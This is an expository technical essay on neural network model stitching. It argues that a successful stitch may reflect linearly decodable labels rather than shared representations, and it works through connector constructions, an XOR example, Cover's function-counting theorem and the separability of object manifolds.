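# Why stitching two neural networks can be easy: the linear decodability of random high-dimensional features

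## What stitching is, and two ways to explain its success

Model stitching compares two neural networks by joining the first layers of one to the last layers of the other through a small trainable layer and measuring how well the hybrid does the task. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced such joining layers for networks that classify photographs. They wanted to know whether two networks with quite different weights might capture the same visual information, and they saw a hybrid that performed as well as the original network as a sign of this.

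Many researchers have since interpreted successful stitching in the same way. This interpretation assumes that the small connecting layer does little more than translate. But if that layer can learn to solve the task itself, using information that almost any large set of numbers computed from the input would carry, then two networks could stitch well even if they had nothing in common.

### Activations and linear readouts

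A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds an offset to each sum, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The results are the layer's activations. A layer with 512 units produces 512 activations for each input, so it maps each input to a point in 512-dimensional space. This mapping is the layer's representation, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, a layer produces a grid with a short vector (one number per "channel") at every position. Flattening the grid gives a single long vector.

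The individual coordinates of such a vector have no fixed meaning across networks. Shuffling the units of a hidden layer, and the weights of the next layer to match, does not change the function the network computes. But feeding the shuffled activations into the unshuffled next layer would produce garbage. Lenc and Vedaldi saw this in practice when they replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with the first layers of other networks of similar design. When the layers were joined directly, the hybrids' top answer was wrong on more than 99% of test images. With a trained linear layer at the join, and a donor network trained on the same photographs as AlexNet, the error was 43% when the join came after the first convolutional layer, the same as AlexNet's own. When the join came after the fifth, the error was 50%, or 65% if the donor had learned from photographs of places. Lenc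 and Vedaldi noted that even 65% was far better than chance, and concluded that all the features were compatible to some extent.

A linear readout, or linear probe, tests what information a representation makes easily available. The experimenter freezes the network, collects a layer's activation vector *h* for each training input, and trains a classifier that computes one score per category. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus an offset, so the scores are *Vh + a*, where the matrix *V* has one row per category. The classifier predicts the category with the highest score. If it is accurate on new inputs, the category is linearly decodable from that layer. This does not imply that the network uses the information or that training put it there.

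### The procedure and the penalty

The definition of stitching that matters most for this debate comes from *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021), which calls the two networks the bottom model and the top model. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) uses the clearer terms sender and receiver.

1. Take two networks and choose a layer at which to cut each. The first layers of one network are the sender, a function *S* that turns an input *x* into a vector of activations *S(x)*. The remaining layers of the other network are the receiver, a function *R* that turns a vector of activations into an output.
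2. Freeze both parts, so that none of their weights can change.
3. Put a connector between them. In the standard case this is a linear map plus an offset, which turns the sender's vector *h* into *Wh + b*. The matrix *W* has as many columns as the sender has outputs and as many rows as the receiver has inputs.
4. Train *W* and *b*, and nothing else, on labelled examples of the task. At each training step one works out how a small change in each connector weight would alter the final error, which means tracing the error back through the frozen receiver, and then adjusts the connector accordingly.
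5. Measure the stitched network's error on test inputs and subtract the error of the receiver's original, uncut network.

The difference is the stitching penalty:

penalty = min over *W, b* of Error[ *R(W·S(x) + b)* ] − Error[ receiver's original network ]

If the receiver's original network misclassifies 5% of test images and the stitched network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage of stitching, because the result is in the units of the task. The main alternatives, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), give a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is hard to interpret.

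A penalty near zero means that the sender's layers, after a linear adjustment, can replace the layers that the receiver lost. A negative penalty means that the hybrid has a lower error than the original. In their June 2021 preprint, Bansal and colleagues confusingly call a representation at least as good as the receiver's own first layers if the penalty is "non-negative". The penalty is an excess of error, so "at least as good" requires zero or below. They use the sign correctly elsewhere, when they report a negative penalty for senders trained on more data.

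The "min" in the formula refers to the best connector of the permitted kind. Training by small steps may not find that connector, so the measured penalty can be higher than the true one. A low measured penalty proves that a working connector exists, but a high penalty may only mean that training failed to find it. Smith and colleagues make the same point about failed stitches.

In convolutional networks, the connector is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channel vector at every grid position. It can mix channels but cannot move information between parts of the image. Bansal and colleagues add a normalisation step on either side of it, which helps training. They note that this does not enlarge the set of functions the connector can represent. In transformers, which process an input as a sequence of pieces called tokens, the connector applies the same linear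 map to each token's vector.

The training signal can also vary. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues developed stitching independently in the same year, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). They distinguish task-loss matching (step 4 above) from direct matching, which fits the connector without labels to reproduce the activations the receiver normally gets.

### The Anna Karenina scenario

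Bansal and colleagues used stitching to decide between two accounts of how training shapes a network's internal representations. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that differ in their random starting weights, design or training objective end up with completely incompatible representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, every successful network ends up with roughly the same representations. If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, connecting the first layers of one successful network to the later layers of another should cause little loss of performance, and the first layers of a better network should improve a worse one.

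Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used six designs, including a 164-layer residual network and a vision transformer. Stitching the two networks in a pair gave a penalty of at most about 3 points at every layer tested. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, networks that had learned their features without labels stitched to a conventionally trained one with a penalty of up to 5 points. A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Even senders trained only to tell animals from objects stitched well to a network trained on all ten categories, in the first half of their layers. Bansal and colleagues concluded that separate training runs reach different weights but give "essentially equivalent internal representations", and they conjectured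 that this holds for almost all pairs of identically trained networks of natural designs.

Inferring similar representations from a low penalty requires the premise, which they state outright, that two networks of the same design with very different internals would fail to stitch. If this premise is false, a low penalty is compatible with almost any amount of difference, and the experiments above show only that the networks are all good at the task.

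Bansal and colleagues support the premise mainly by pointing to the weakness of the connector. A powerful enough connector could learn to turn any representation into any other, and stitching would then measure the connector's capacity to learn. In the extreme case, retraining all of the receiver's layers could produce a strong network whatever the quality of the sender. They therefore restrict the connector to linear maps. A linear connector adds no nonlinear step, and when both networks share a design it can be merged into a neighbouring layer, so the stitched network has exactly the same architecture as the two originals. The connector is also meant to be small enough that it can only align one set of coordinates with another, not improve the model. As a check, they tested an untrained sender and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

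The check is real evidence, but the argument from weakness is less convincing. Restricting the connector to linear maps limits what it can compute from a vector, but not the information already available in the vector. A linear readout is also a linear map, and a smaller one. Reading ten categories from a vector of 768 numbers takes 7,680 weights, whereas the connector in the vision transformer experiment, a 768-by-768 matrix, has 589,824. So a linear connector is too weak to learn the task only if a linear readout of the same activations would also be too weak. Bansal and colleagues discuss linear readouts as a competing measure of representation quality, but set them aside because early layers give poor linear readouts even in good networks. They do not consider that the connector might be acting as a linear readout at other layers.

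### The rival explanation

If the category of each input is linearly decodable from the sender's activations, some linear map turns those activations into a good prediction of the category. Connector training, which rewards only correct final answers, can find that map. The connector then only has to pass the prediction to the receiver in a form that the receiver's frozen layers turn into the right output. On this account, the connector is a new classifier trained on the task's labels, and the receiver only converts its prediction into the output. The sender's features need not resemble anything in the receiver's original network. Smith and colleagues hold a version of this view. They think their stitches worked largely because the senders' representations were well clustered by category, whatever cues in the input had produced the clusters. A stronger version doesn't require a trained sender.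 If a large enough layer of random nonlinear features already makes the categories linearly decodable, stitching could make an untrained network appear similar to a trained one.

The criticism has gained support, at least for connectors trained on the task. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree with Smith and colleagues that stitching can make networks that rely on different cues look misleadingly similar. They propose a way to repair the method, which suggests they still see some value in it.

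Stitching two good networks trained on the same task cannot show which explanation is correct, because both predict a low penalty. The connector could be translating a code the networks share, or it could be using the fact that the categories are linearly decodable from the later layers of any good classifier. The predictions differ when the sender has learned nothing relevant to the task, such as an untrained network or one trained on unrelated data. Under the shared-code hypothesis, the penalty should then be large, because the sender lacks the features that the receiver's layers work with and no linear change of coordinates will supply them. Under the decodability explanation, the penalty should be small wherever a linear readout of the sender's activations is accurate, and should grow as the readout gets worse, regardless of how the sender was trained.

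Both explanations predict that stitching will fail if the sender maps every image to the same vector, because no connector can restore lost information. The decodability explanation therefore does not predict that every pair of networks can be stitched. A useful test needs a sender that has learned nothing about the task but still passes on information about the input, and it must measure both the stitching penalty and the accuracy of a linear readout on that sender. The result may well fall between what the two explanations predict. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests that stitching from a randomly initialised network could quantify the "unwanted learning" that a connector does. Under this approach, the random sender sets a baseline, and only the amount by which a trained sender beats it can count as evidence that the two networks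 learned something in common.

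## How a linear readout becomes a working connector

Under fairly mild conditions, an accurate linear readout of the sender guarantees a low stitching penalty, and one can prove this by constructing the connector explicitly. The result needs proof because linear decodability depends only on the sender, while stitching also depends on the receiver, whose frozen layers are suited to a particular kind of activation. The algebra is exact when the cut leaves the receiver with only its final linear layer. For earlier cuts, the same idea works near a well-chosen point, under more conditions.

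### When the receiver is a single linear layer

Suppose the task has *K* categories and the receiver is only a final classifier layer, which takes a vector *z* of *m* activations and computes one score per category, *Uz + c*. The matrix *U* has *K* rows and *m* columns, and *c* is a vector of offsets. Given any linear readout of the sender's activations *h*, with scores *Vh + a*, the connector has to make the receiver's classifier output exactly these scores.

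To do so it must turn *h* into a vector *z* that satisfies *Uz + c = Vh + a*. This equation has a solution for every possible right-hand side if *U* has rank *K*, meaning that no row of *U* is a weighted sum of the others. That requires *m* to be at least *K*. There are usually many solutions, and a standard matrix, the pseudoinverse *U⁺ = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹*, picks the shortest. Multiplying by *U⁺* and then by *U* leaves any list of *K* scores unchanged, because *UU⁺* is the identity matrix. The connector is

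*T(h) = U⁺(Vh + a − c)*

This is a linear map plus an offset, with *W = U⁺V* and *b = U⁺(a − c)*, so it belongs to the permitted kind. Feeding its output to the receiver gives

*U·T(h) + c = UU⁺(Vh + a − c) + c = Vh + a*

The stitched network thus has the same scores as the readout on every input, including inputs outside the training set.

The reverse also holds. Whatever *W* and *b* are, the stitched network computes *UWh + (Ub + c)*, which is itself a linear readout of *h*. The possible stitched networks and the possible linear readouts are therefore the same set of classifiers, and

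penalty = Error[ best linear readout of *S(x)* ] − Error[ receiver's original network ]

This formula depends on the receiver's accuracy but not on its features. At this layer, a penalty near zero means that a linear classifier on the sender's activations can be as accurate as the receiver's original network. It gives no further information about how similar the two networks are.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves a version of this result for squared error. The proof splits the stitched network's error into the error of the best readout and a term for the mismatch between *UW* and *V*, then chooses *W* to remove the mismatch. The lemma omits offsets and assumes only that *m* is at least *K*, but it also needs *U* to have full rank. If two rows of *U* were identical, the difference between those two categories' scores would be the same for every input, and no connector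 could change it. The condition is slightly weaker for classification, because adding the same number to every score does not change which one is highest. *U* only needs to be able to produce every pattern of differences between scores, which takes *K* − 1 independent directions.

In principle, training also finds this connector. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is low when a network gives the correct category a high probability. The stitched network's scores depend linearly on *W* and *b*, so the loss is a convex function of them, and training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Training the connector amounts to training a linear readout in different coordinates.

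This case occurs in real experiments. Smith and colleagues cut residual networks at several points, and after the last cut the receiver only averages over the image grid and applies the final classifier. Averaging is linear too, so the result applies exactly, with *h* as the sender's activations averaged over the grid. The receiver is wide enough, because ResNet-50, the network they used for ImageNet, has 2,048 channels at that point and 1,000 categories to separate.

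### When the receiver has further layers

Most stitching experiments also cut the networks earlier, where the receiver is nonlinear. Many image networks, however, use only piecewise-linear operations, such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For such a network the space of possible receiver inputs divides into regions, and within each region the whole receiver acts as one linear map plus an offset. If *p* is a point inside a region, then for every *z* in the same region

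*R(z) = R(p) + J(z − p)*

where *J*, the Jacobian, is the *K*-by-*m* matrix of slopes. Its entry in row *k* and column *j* is the rate at which score *k* changes as activation *j* changes. Transformers use smooth nonlinear functions, so for them the formula is an approximation that improves as *z* gets closer to *p*.

Suppose that *p* is a tie, meaning that the receiver gives all *K* categories the same score there, and that *J* has rank *K*. Take the same readout *Vh + a* as before and define the connector

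*T(h) = p + δJ⁺(Vh + a)*

where δ is a small positive number. As long as *T(h)* stays inside the region around *p*,

*R(T(h)) = R(p) + δJJ⁺(Vh + a) = R(p) + δ(Vh + a)*

The term *R(p)* adds the same amount to every score, and multiplying by a positive δ preserves their order, so the stitched network predicts the same category as the readout. The connector in effect moves the linear classifier to a point where the receiver scores all categories equally, and a small shift from there can select any category. As in the linear case, *K* − 1 directions suffice if they can produce every pattern of score differences.

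How small δ must be depends on the data. If the region contains a ball of radius ρ around *p*, and the vectors *J⁺(Vh + a)* have length at most *L*, any δ below ρ/*L* is small enough. A finite set of inputs always has such an *L*. A new input with unusually large activations could be mapped outside the region, where the guarantee no longer holds.

This construction is elementary algebra, but the idea seems to appear only informally in the stitching literature. *Model Stitching* (2023) joined sender layers to receiver layers at different depths, and stitches from late sender layers into much earlier receiver layers reached high accuracy. This was unexpected, because each layer supposedly discards detail that the next cannot recover, so a layer should match only its near neighbours. The paper suggested that the connector might generate "generic, albeit unrealistic" features that the receiver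 classifies as required. The construction above is one way this could happen. The categories are usually easy to decode from a late sender layer, and the connector has to pass on only the category, so it does not need the lost detail.

A related argument explains adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker repurposes a frozen image classifier by adding one fixed pattern to every input and pairing each new label with an old one. For example, the digit 0 might count as "tench", a fish. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) uses the network's slopes at its inputs to model this, and concludes that reprogramming is easier when inputs have many dimensions and the slopes for different inputs point in similar directions. A connector has more freedom than a fixed pattern because it produces a different vector for each input. It can bring all inputs close to a single point,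 so that only the slopes at that point matter.

### A worked example: XOR

Let the input be two numbers, *x1* and *x2*, each either 1 or −1. The task, known as XOR, is to decide whether they differ. No linear readout of *x1* and *x2* alone can do this. If the sender outputs *(x1, x2, x1·x2)*, a linear readout can do it by negating the third number, which gives 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match.

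Let the receiver take two activations and compute ReLU(*z1*) − ReLU(*z2*), where a positive result means "different" and a negative one "same". One score is enough because there are only two categories. At *p* = (1, 1) the score is zero, so *p* is a tie. Both activations are positive there, which means that near *p* the receiver computes *z1* − *z2*. Its slopes are *J* = (1, −1), and the pseudoinverse *J⁺* is the column (0.5, −0.5). With δ = 0.5 the connector is

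*z1 = 1 − 0.25·x1·x2*, *z2 = 1 + 0.25·x1·x2*

| Input | Sender's output | Readout's score | Connector's output | Receiver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | −1 | (0.75, 1.25) | −0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | (0.75, 1.25) | −0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | +1 | (1.25, 0.75) | +0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | +1 | (1.25, 0.75) | +0.5 |

All four answers are correct, and the receiver's scores are the readout's scores times δ. The argument doesn't depend on the receiver's original training task. If the receiver were the end of a network that tells cats from dogs, with *z1* as evidence for a cat and *z2* as evidence for a dog, the stitched network would solve XOR just as well.

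The connector in this example works, but training would favour a different one. If the receiver's score feeds the usual logistic function, a score of 0.5 gives the correct answer a probability of only about 62%, so cross-entropy is still high. Any δ below 2 keeps both activations positive and the formula exact. At δ = 4 the connector's outputs are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), outside the region where the formula is exact, and the receiver's scores are 3 and −3 instead of the predicted 4 and −4. The answers are still correct, with a probability of about 95%. Training would therefore increase δ well beyond the range in which the proof applies. The proof uses a small δ to show that a connector exists, and trained connectors need not look like this one.

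### A stitch can beat the readout

With a nonlinear receiver, the best readout only sets an upper limit on the best stitched network's error. The receiver's remaining layers can contribute computation of their own. Change the XOR receiver slightly, so that its score is ReLU(*z1*) − ReLU(*z2*) − 0.5, and let the sender output only *x1* and *x2*. The connector

*z1 = x1 + x2 + 1*, *z2 = 2(x1 + x2)*

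gives a score of 0.5 when the inputs differ, −1.5 when both are 1 and −0.5 when both are −1. The stitched network gets all four cases right, although the best linear readout of *x1* and *x2* gets only three. So a low penalty at an early layer does not prove that the categories are linearly decodable from the sender.

Results from large pretrained vision models fit this one-sided relation. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), hybrids of two such models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, could substantially outperform linear readouts of either model. The gain might come simply from the connector adapting to the new task, so the paper also tests each model stitched to itself. The hybrids beat these baselines too, which suggests that the connector's own learning does not account for the whole gain.

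### Where the construction breaks down

With two categories, any receiver that predicts each of them for some input must have a tie, because the difference between two continuous scores cannot change sign without passing through zero, although the slopes may be zero there. With three categories, a three-way tie need not exist. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the scores −*z1*, 1 + |*z2*| and *z1*. Each category has the highest score for some input, but the first and third scores are equal only when both are 0, and the second is never below 1.

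Stitching can still succeed in such cases if the sender's activations form tight clusters, one per category. If no cluster centre is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), a linear map plus an offset can send the centres to any *K* points. With three categories, this condition holds when the centres do not lie on one line. The experimenter could send them to (−5, 0), (0, 0) and (5, 0), where the receiver above predicts the first, second and third category respectively. Clusters that are tight enough stay on the right side of the receiver's boundaries after the map. This argument requires no tie and no condition on the receiver's slopes, and it supports the view of Smith and colleagues that good clustering explains most of their successful stitches.

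The layer's width also limits the construction around a tie. With *K* categories, the construction needs *K* − 1 independent directions among *m* activations, so it can't work with more than *m* + 1 categories. This limit matters for a thousand categories and a narrow layer, but not for ten categories and a layer of several hundred units.

A more serious restriction applies to convolutional networks and transformers. The derivation assumes that the connector can combine all of the sender's activations, but the usual connectors treat each grid position or token separately. (If the two grids differ in size, a fixed resizing step comes first, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) sets out.) Write *hᵢ* for the sender's vector at position *i*. The receiver then gets *Whᵢ + b* at that position, with the same *W* and *b* everywhere. Two things change:

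- The tie *p* must have the same vector at every position, because the connector has only one offset to offer.
- Near such a tie, the scores change by the sum of *JᵢWhᵢ* over all positions, where *Jᵢ* holds the receiver's slopes at position *i*. The connector can therefore reproduce only readouts whose weights at each position have the form *JᵢW* for a single shared *W*.

That is a much smaller family. For a sender layer with 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, a ten-category readout of the flattened activations has 40,960 weights, not counting offsets, while a connector into a 64-channel receiver has 4,096. If the receiver has the same slopes at every position, the connector can reproduce only readouts of the sender's activations averaged over positions, which contain no information about where a feature occurred. So a layer could allow an accurate readout from its flattened activations and still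 stitch badly.

Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for an untrained sender, but their convolutional networks used position-wise connectors. They did not report how well a linear readout of the same sender would have done. Their result shows that these connectors could not learn the task from the sender's activations, but it doesn't show whether a connector with access to the whole vector could have.

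Finally, training may miss a connector that exists. When the receiver has several layers, the loss is generally not convex, and the training signal must pass back through frozen layers that may be insensitive to the connector's output at its random starting point. The construction suggests a way to tell this failure from the absence of a working connector. An experimenter can train a readout, search for a tie, compute *W* and *b* from the formula and start training there. If a stitch fails from a random start but succeeds from this one, a working connector exists and the first training run missed it. Csiszárik and colleagues similarly trained connectors from 50 random starts and from 50 least-squares solutions to the direct matching problem. Their least-squares starts rely on the receiver's usual activations being the right target, whereas a start built from a readout uses only the sender's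 information about the labels.

### What to look for in trained connectors

The construction gives a more precise version of the prediction that stitching succeeds where a linear readout does. For a cut just before the final classifier, the errors of the stitched network and the readout should agree closely. For earlier cuts and connectors with access to the whole vector, the best stitched network should do at least as well as the readout wherever a suitable tie exists. If a sender's readout is accurate but its stitch fails, that would suggest a training problem or one of the other limits above.

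The choice of labels should hardly matter either, because the formulas work for any linear readout, including one that gives every category the wrong label. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the connector on shifted labels, so that a 0 counted as a 1, a 1 as a 2 and so on. The stitch worked, especially at later layers. A connector that only translated between two codes would have kept each digit's original label.

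Direct matching should give different results from task-loss matching. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* also includes a theorem for nonlinear receivers that do not amplify small changes too strongly. If a linear map of the sender's activations closely reproduces the receiver's usual activations, the stitched network's error cannot be much higher than that of the receiver's original network. But a low stitched error does not imply a close match. In the XOR example, the connector sends the inputs to two points near (1, 1), whatever activations the receiver normally gets.

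Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a more general statement for connectors that can approximate any function. If the receiver makes the best possible use of its usual activations, a sender stitches perfectly if and only if those activations add no information about the labels to what the sender's activations provide. This condition concerns only the labels, so it does not establish whether the networks share features. For linear connectors, the information must also be in a form that a linear map followed by the receiver can use. They also made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 trained image classifiers. Stitched networks often kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy even when the two layers' activations were quite dissimilar by other measures. None of the comparisons included an untrained sender.

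The construction also implies that a connector can have low rank. The matrix *J⁺V* has rank at most *K*, and subtracting the average score from the readout lowers this bound to *K* − 1. For ten categories, a connector of rank nine is enough, even between layers with 512 units each. A connector that translated a whole shared code would generally need a much higher rank, so the rank of a trained connector is evidence of whether it does so (the measurements are in a later section).

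Such a connector can also feed the receiver activations unlike any it received in training, since a tie need not resemble the activations of a real image. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) raises two related objections to using stitching as a measure of similarity. A connector can use directions in the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's own network, and it can ignore the normal variation in the receiver's activations. The XOR connector could do both, because it uses only the sender's third number, which the rest of the sender's original network might not use, and it sends every input in a category to the same point. The experimenter can avoid unfamiliar activations when the sender's activations are tightly clustered, by choosing the receiver's typical activation for each category as the target. The connector's outputs would then look normal even if the sender had learned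 nothing in common with the receiver.

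## Cover's theorem and the number of labellings a hyperplane can realise

An accurate linear readout can be turned into a working connector, so the case for the decodability explanation depends on when accurate readouts exist. The usual citation is Cover's theorem, which counts the ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points into two groups. Cover gave the argument in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and a 1965 journal paper on systems of linear inequalities made it famous. The theorem shows that a wide enough layer can fit any labels. It does not explain why layers of ordinary width can decode the categories of tens of thousands of images, though people also use it for that.

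### What the theorem counts

There are 2^N ways to label *N* points + or −, where each point is a vector of *d* numbers. A labelling is linearly separable if some weight vector *w* makes *w·x* positive for every + point and negative for every − point. The hyperplane *w·x* = 0 passes through the origin, but appending a constant 1 to every vector gives it an offset, because the last weight then adds the same amount to every score. *d* counts all the free weights, including any offset, so points in a plane with an offset have *d* = 3.

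The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of the vectors are linearly independent. For points in a plane, separated by a line that need not pass through the origin, this means no three points lie on one line. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution meet the condition with probability one. Real activations can violate it, for example if some units output zero for every input. A hyperplane may then realise fewer labellings than the formula gives.

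For points in general position, the number of linearly separable labellings is

*C(N, d)* = 2 · Σ (*k* from 0 to *d* − 1) of binom(*N* − 1, *k*)

where binom(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*, and is zero when *k* exceeds *n*. The positions of the points do not appear in the formula. Moving the points changes which labellings are separable but not how many.

### The proof

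*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short version of the proof, which adds one point at a time. Suppose *N* points have *C(N, d)* separable labellings, and we add a new point *x*. Each of these labellings extends to at least one separable labelling of all *N* + 1 points, because a hyperplane that separates the old points also puts *x* on one side. Some extend in both ways, and the remaining step is to count them.

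A labelling of the old points can be extended with either label for *x* exactly when some hyperplane that realises that labelling passes through *x*. If such a hyperplane exists, tilting it slightly can put *x* on either side without moving any old point across. Conversely, suppose two weight vectors realise the same old labelling, but one puts *x* on the + side and the other puts it on the − side. Moving in a straight line from the first vector to the second keeps every old point on its correct side, because a weighted average of two scores with the same sign has that sign. The score of *x* goes from positive to negative, so some intermediate vector gives it a score of zero, and that vector's hyperplane passes through *x*.

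A hyperplane through *x* has a weight vector at right angles to *x*. Such vectors form a space of *d* − 1 dimensions, and only the old points' projections onto that space affect their scores. The projections are also in general position. The number of labellings that extend in both ways is therefore *C(N, d − 1)*, and

*C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)*

One point has two labellings, so *C(1, d)* = 2 for any *d* ≥ 1, and *C(N, 0)* = 0. The recurrence gives every other value, as this table shows for up to four points.

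| Points | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 | *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |

Each entry is the sum of the entry directly above it and the entry above and to the left. Binomial coefficients follow the same kind of rule, binom(*N*, *k*) = binom(*N* − 1, *k*) + binom(*N* − 1, *k* − 1), and summing it over *k* shows that the formula satisfies the recurrence for all *N* and *d*.

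The 14 in the last row is the XOR problem. Four points at the corners of a square, with an offset, allow 14 of the 16 labellings. The missing two are XOR and the same labelling with the signs reversed. Adding the product *x1·x2* as a further coordinate raises *d* to 4, and all 16 become separable. (The worked connector for XOR used the same coordinate.)

The extra coordinate is one case of a more general point in Cover's report. The coordinates can be any fixed functions of the input, such as products of pixel values, provided the resulting vectors are in general position. The count then applies with *d* equal to the number of functions, and a hyperplane in the new space corresponds to a curved surface in the original one. Random nonlinear features are also fixed functions of the input, which is why the theorem comes up in discussions of random networks. Random linear features don't help,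 because 10,000 random weighted sums of an image's 3,072 pixel values still span at most 3,072 dimensions.

### What the count gives for a layer of 512 units

Dividing *C(N, d)* by 2^N gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. This equals the probability that *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than *d* heads, so it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *N* passes 2*d*. For *d* = 512:

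| Points *N* | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 512 | all |
| 950 | about 99% |
| 1,024 | exactly half |
| 1,100 | about 1% |
| 50,000 | about 10^−13,815 |

Cover took 2*d*, or two random patterns per adjustable weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. This confirmed what other researchers had found in experiments. Adding an offset to a classifier on 512 activations raises *d* to 513 and changes the last entry only to about 10^−13,813.

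These sizes are common. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, for example, trained a linear readout from 512 activations to ten categories on 50,000 labelled images. If those labels had been arbitrary, a hyperplane would have had essentially no chance of separating the images.

Cover's theorem counts only perfect separations, but the count can be extended to real readouts, which make mistakes. With *d* = 512 and 50,000 points, there are about 10^1,236 separable labellings, and each has at most about 10^7,059 others within 5,000 errors of it (10% of the points). Hyperplanes can therefore fit at most about 10^8,296 of the 10^15,051 labellings with 90% accuracy, a share below 10^−6,700. By the same reasoning, for almost all random labellings even the best hyperplane misclassifies at least about a third of the points. The final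 classifier of any good ten-category image network is a linear readout, and it makes far fewer errors.

Labelling ten categories also differs from assigning random signs, because separating one category from the rest puts + on only a tenth of the points. A hyperplane can realise such lopsided labellings more easily. When + falls on a small fraction *f* of random points, the capacity grows roughly as 1/(*f*·|log *f*|) points per weight. At *f* = 0.1 this gives about four, whereas this example has 98 images per weight.

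### Fitting labels and predicting new ones

The popular version of the theorem is that projecting data nonlinearly into a high-dimensional space makes it likely to be linearly separable. This is true when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of points. A layer with 50,000 random nonlinear features could normally fit any labels on 50,000 images, even labels assigned by coin toss. A perfect fit on those images is therefore no evidence that the layer carries information about the categories. The stitching penalty and the accuracy of a linear readout are measured on new inputs, where this kind of fit may be worthless.

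Cover's report also calls a new point ambiguous if the hyperplanes that fit the training labels do not all put it on the same side. The proof above already counted these cases as the labellings that extend in both ways. For a random separable labelling, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is therefore *C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d)*. With *d* = 512, it is practically 1 at 512 training points, about 95% at 1,024, and about 1% at 50,000. At 1,024 points, a hyperplane can fit half of all labellings, but the fit gives almost no information about the next point's label unless the training method happens to prefer a good hyperplane.

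This reverses the popular argument, because with 98 images per weight the readout has too few dimensions to memorise arbitrary labels. An accurate fit must therefore come from a regularity in how the activations relate to the labels, which one would expect to carry over to new images. Cover wrote that considerations such as "bunching according to category" were outside his report. The activations of real images are bunched in this way, and this matters more for stitching than the number of labellings a hyperplane can realise.

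### From points to clouds

Images of cats produce one cloud of activation vectors, and images of dogs produce another. Neuroscientists call such a cloud an object manifold. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, asked how many clouds a hyperplane can separate when each cloud gets a single random label. A hyperplane that separates two clouds also separates their convex hulls (all the weighted averages of their points), so only a cloud's shape and position matter, and the number of images in it has no direct effect.

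They knew of no full extension of Cover's theorem to clouds of arbitrary shape, but two extreme cases give bounds. If each of *P* clouds shrinks to a point, Cover's count applies with *P* in place of *N*, and the capacity is 2*d* clouds. At the other extreme, each cloud fills a *D*-dimensional subspace. To give a whole subspace one label, the weight vector must be perpendicular to every direction in it, because otherwise the score would change sign somewhere along that direction. For *P* clouds this removes *PD* dimensions and leaves *P* points to separate in *d* − *PD* dimensions, so the count is *C(P, d − PD)* and the capacity is 2*d*/(1 + 2*D*) clouds.

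Even in this worst case, a hyperplane can realise every labelling when there are few categories. Suppose a layer with *d* = 512 contains ten clouds, each filling its own 50-dimensional flat. That leaves 512 − 500 = 12 dimensions for ten points, so all 1,024 ways of labelling the clouds are separable, however many images there are and however far each cloud extends. At *D* = 51, only two dimensions remain, and only 20 of the 1,024 labellings are separable. So ten categories that each vary in 50 dimensions can be linearly decodable from 512 units, even though 50,000 images with random labels cannot.

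Real clouds lie between the two extremes. They vary in many directions, but only by a limited amount in each. Chung and colleagues showed that the hyperplane with the widest margin depends on at most one point per cloud, its anchor point, which may be a weighted average of the cloud's points. A cloud's anchor point moves when the labels or positions of the other clouds change, and the spread of its anchor points defines an effective radius *R* (relative to the distance between cloud centres) and an effective dimension *D*. The capacity is close to that of balls with the same *R* and *D*.

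The product *R*·√*D* matters most for such balls, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) notes that the capacity stays the same as long as this product does. This is because a typical random weight vector gives the points in a ball of radius *R* in *D* dimensions scores that extend about *R*·√*D* on either side of the centre's score. If this spread is much smaller than the typical score of a centre, the ball behaves like a single point, and the number of things to separate is close to the number of categories. If it is much larger, the weight vector has to be nearly orthogonal to most of the ball's directions, as in the flat case.

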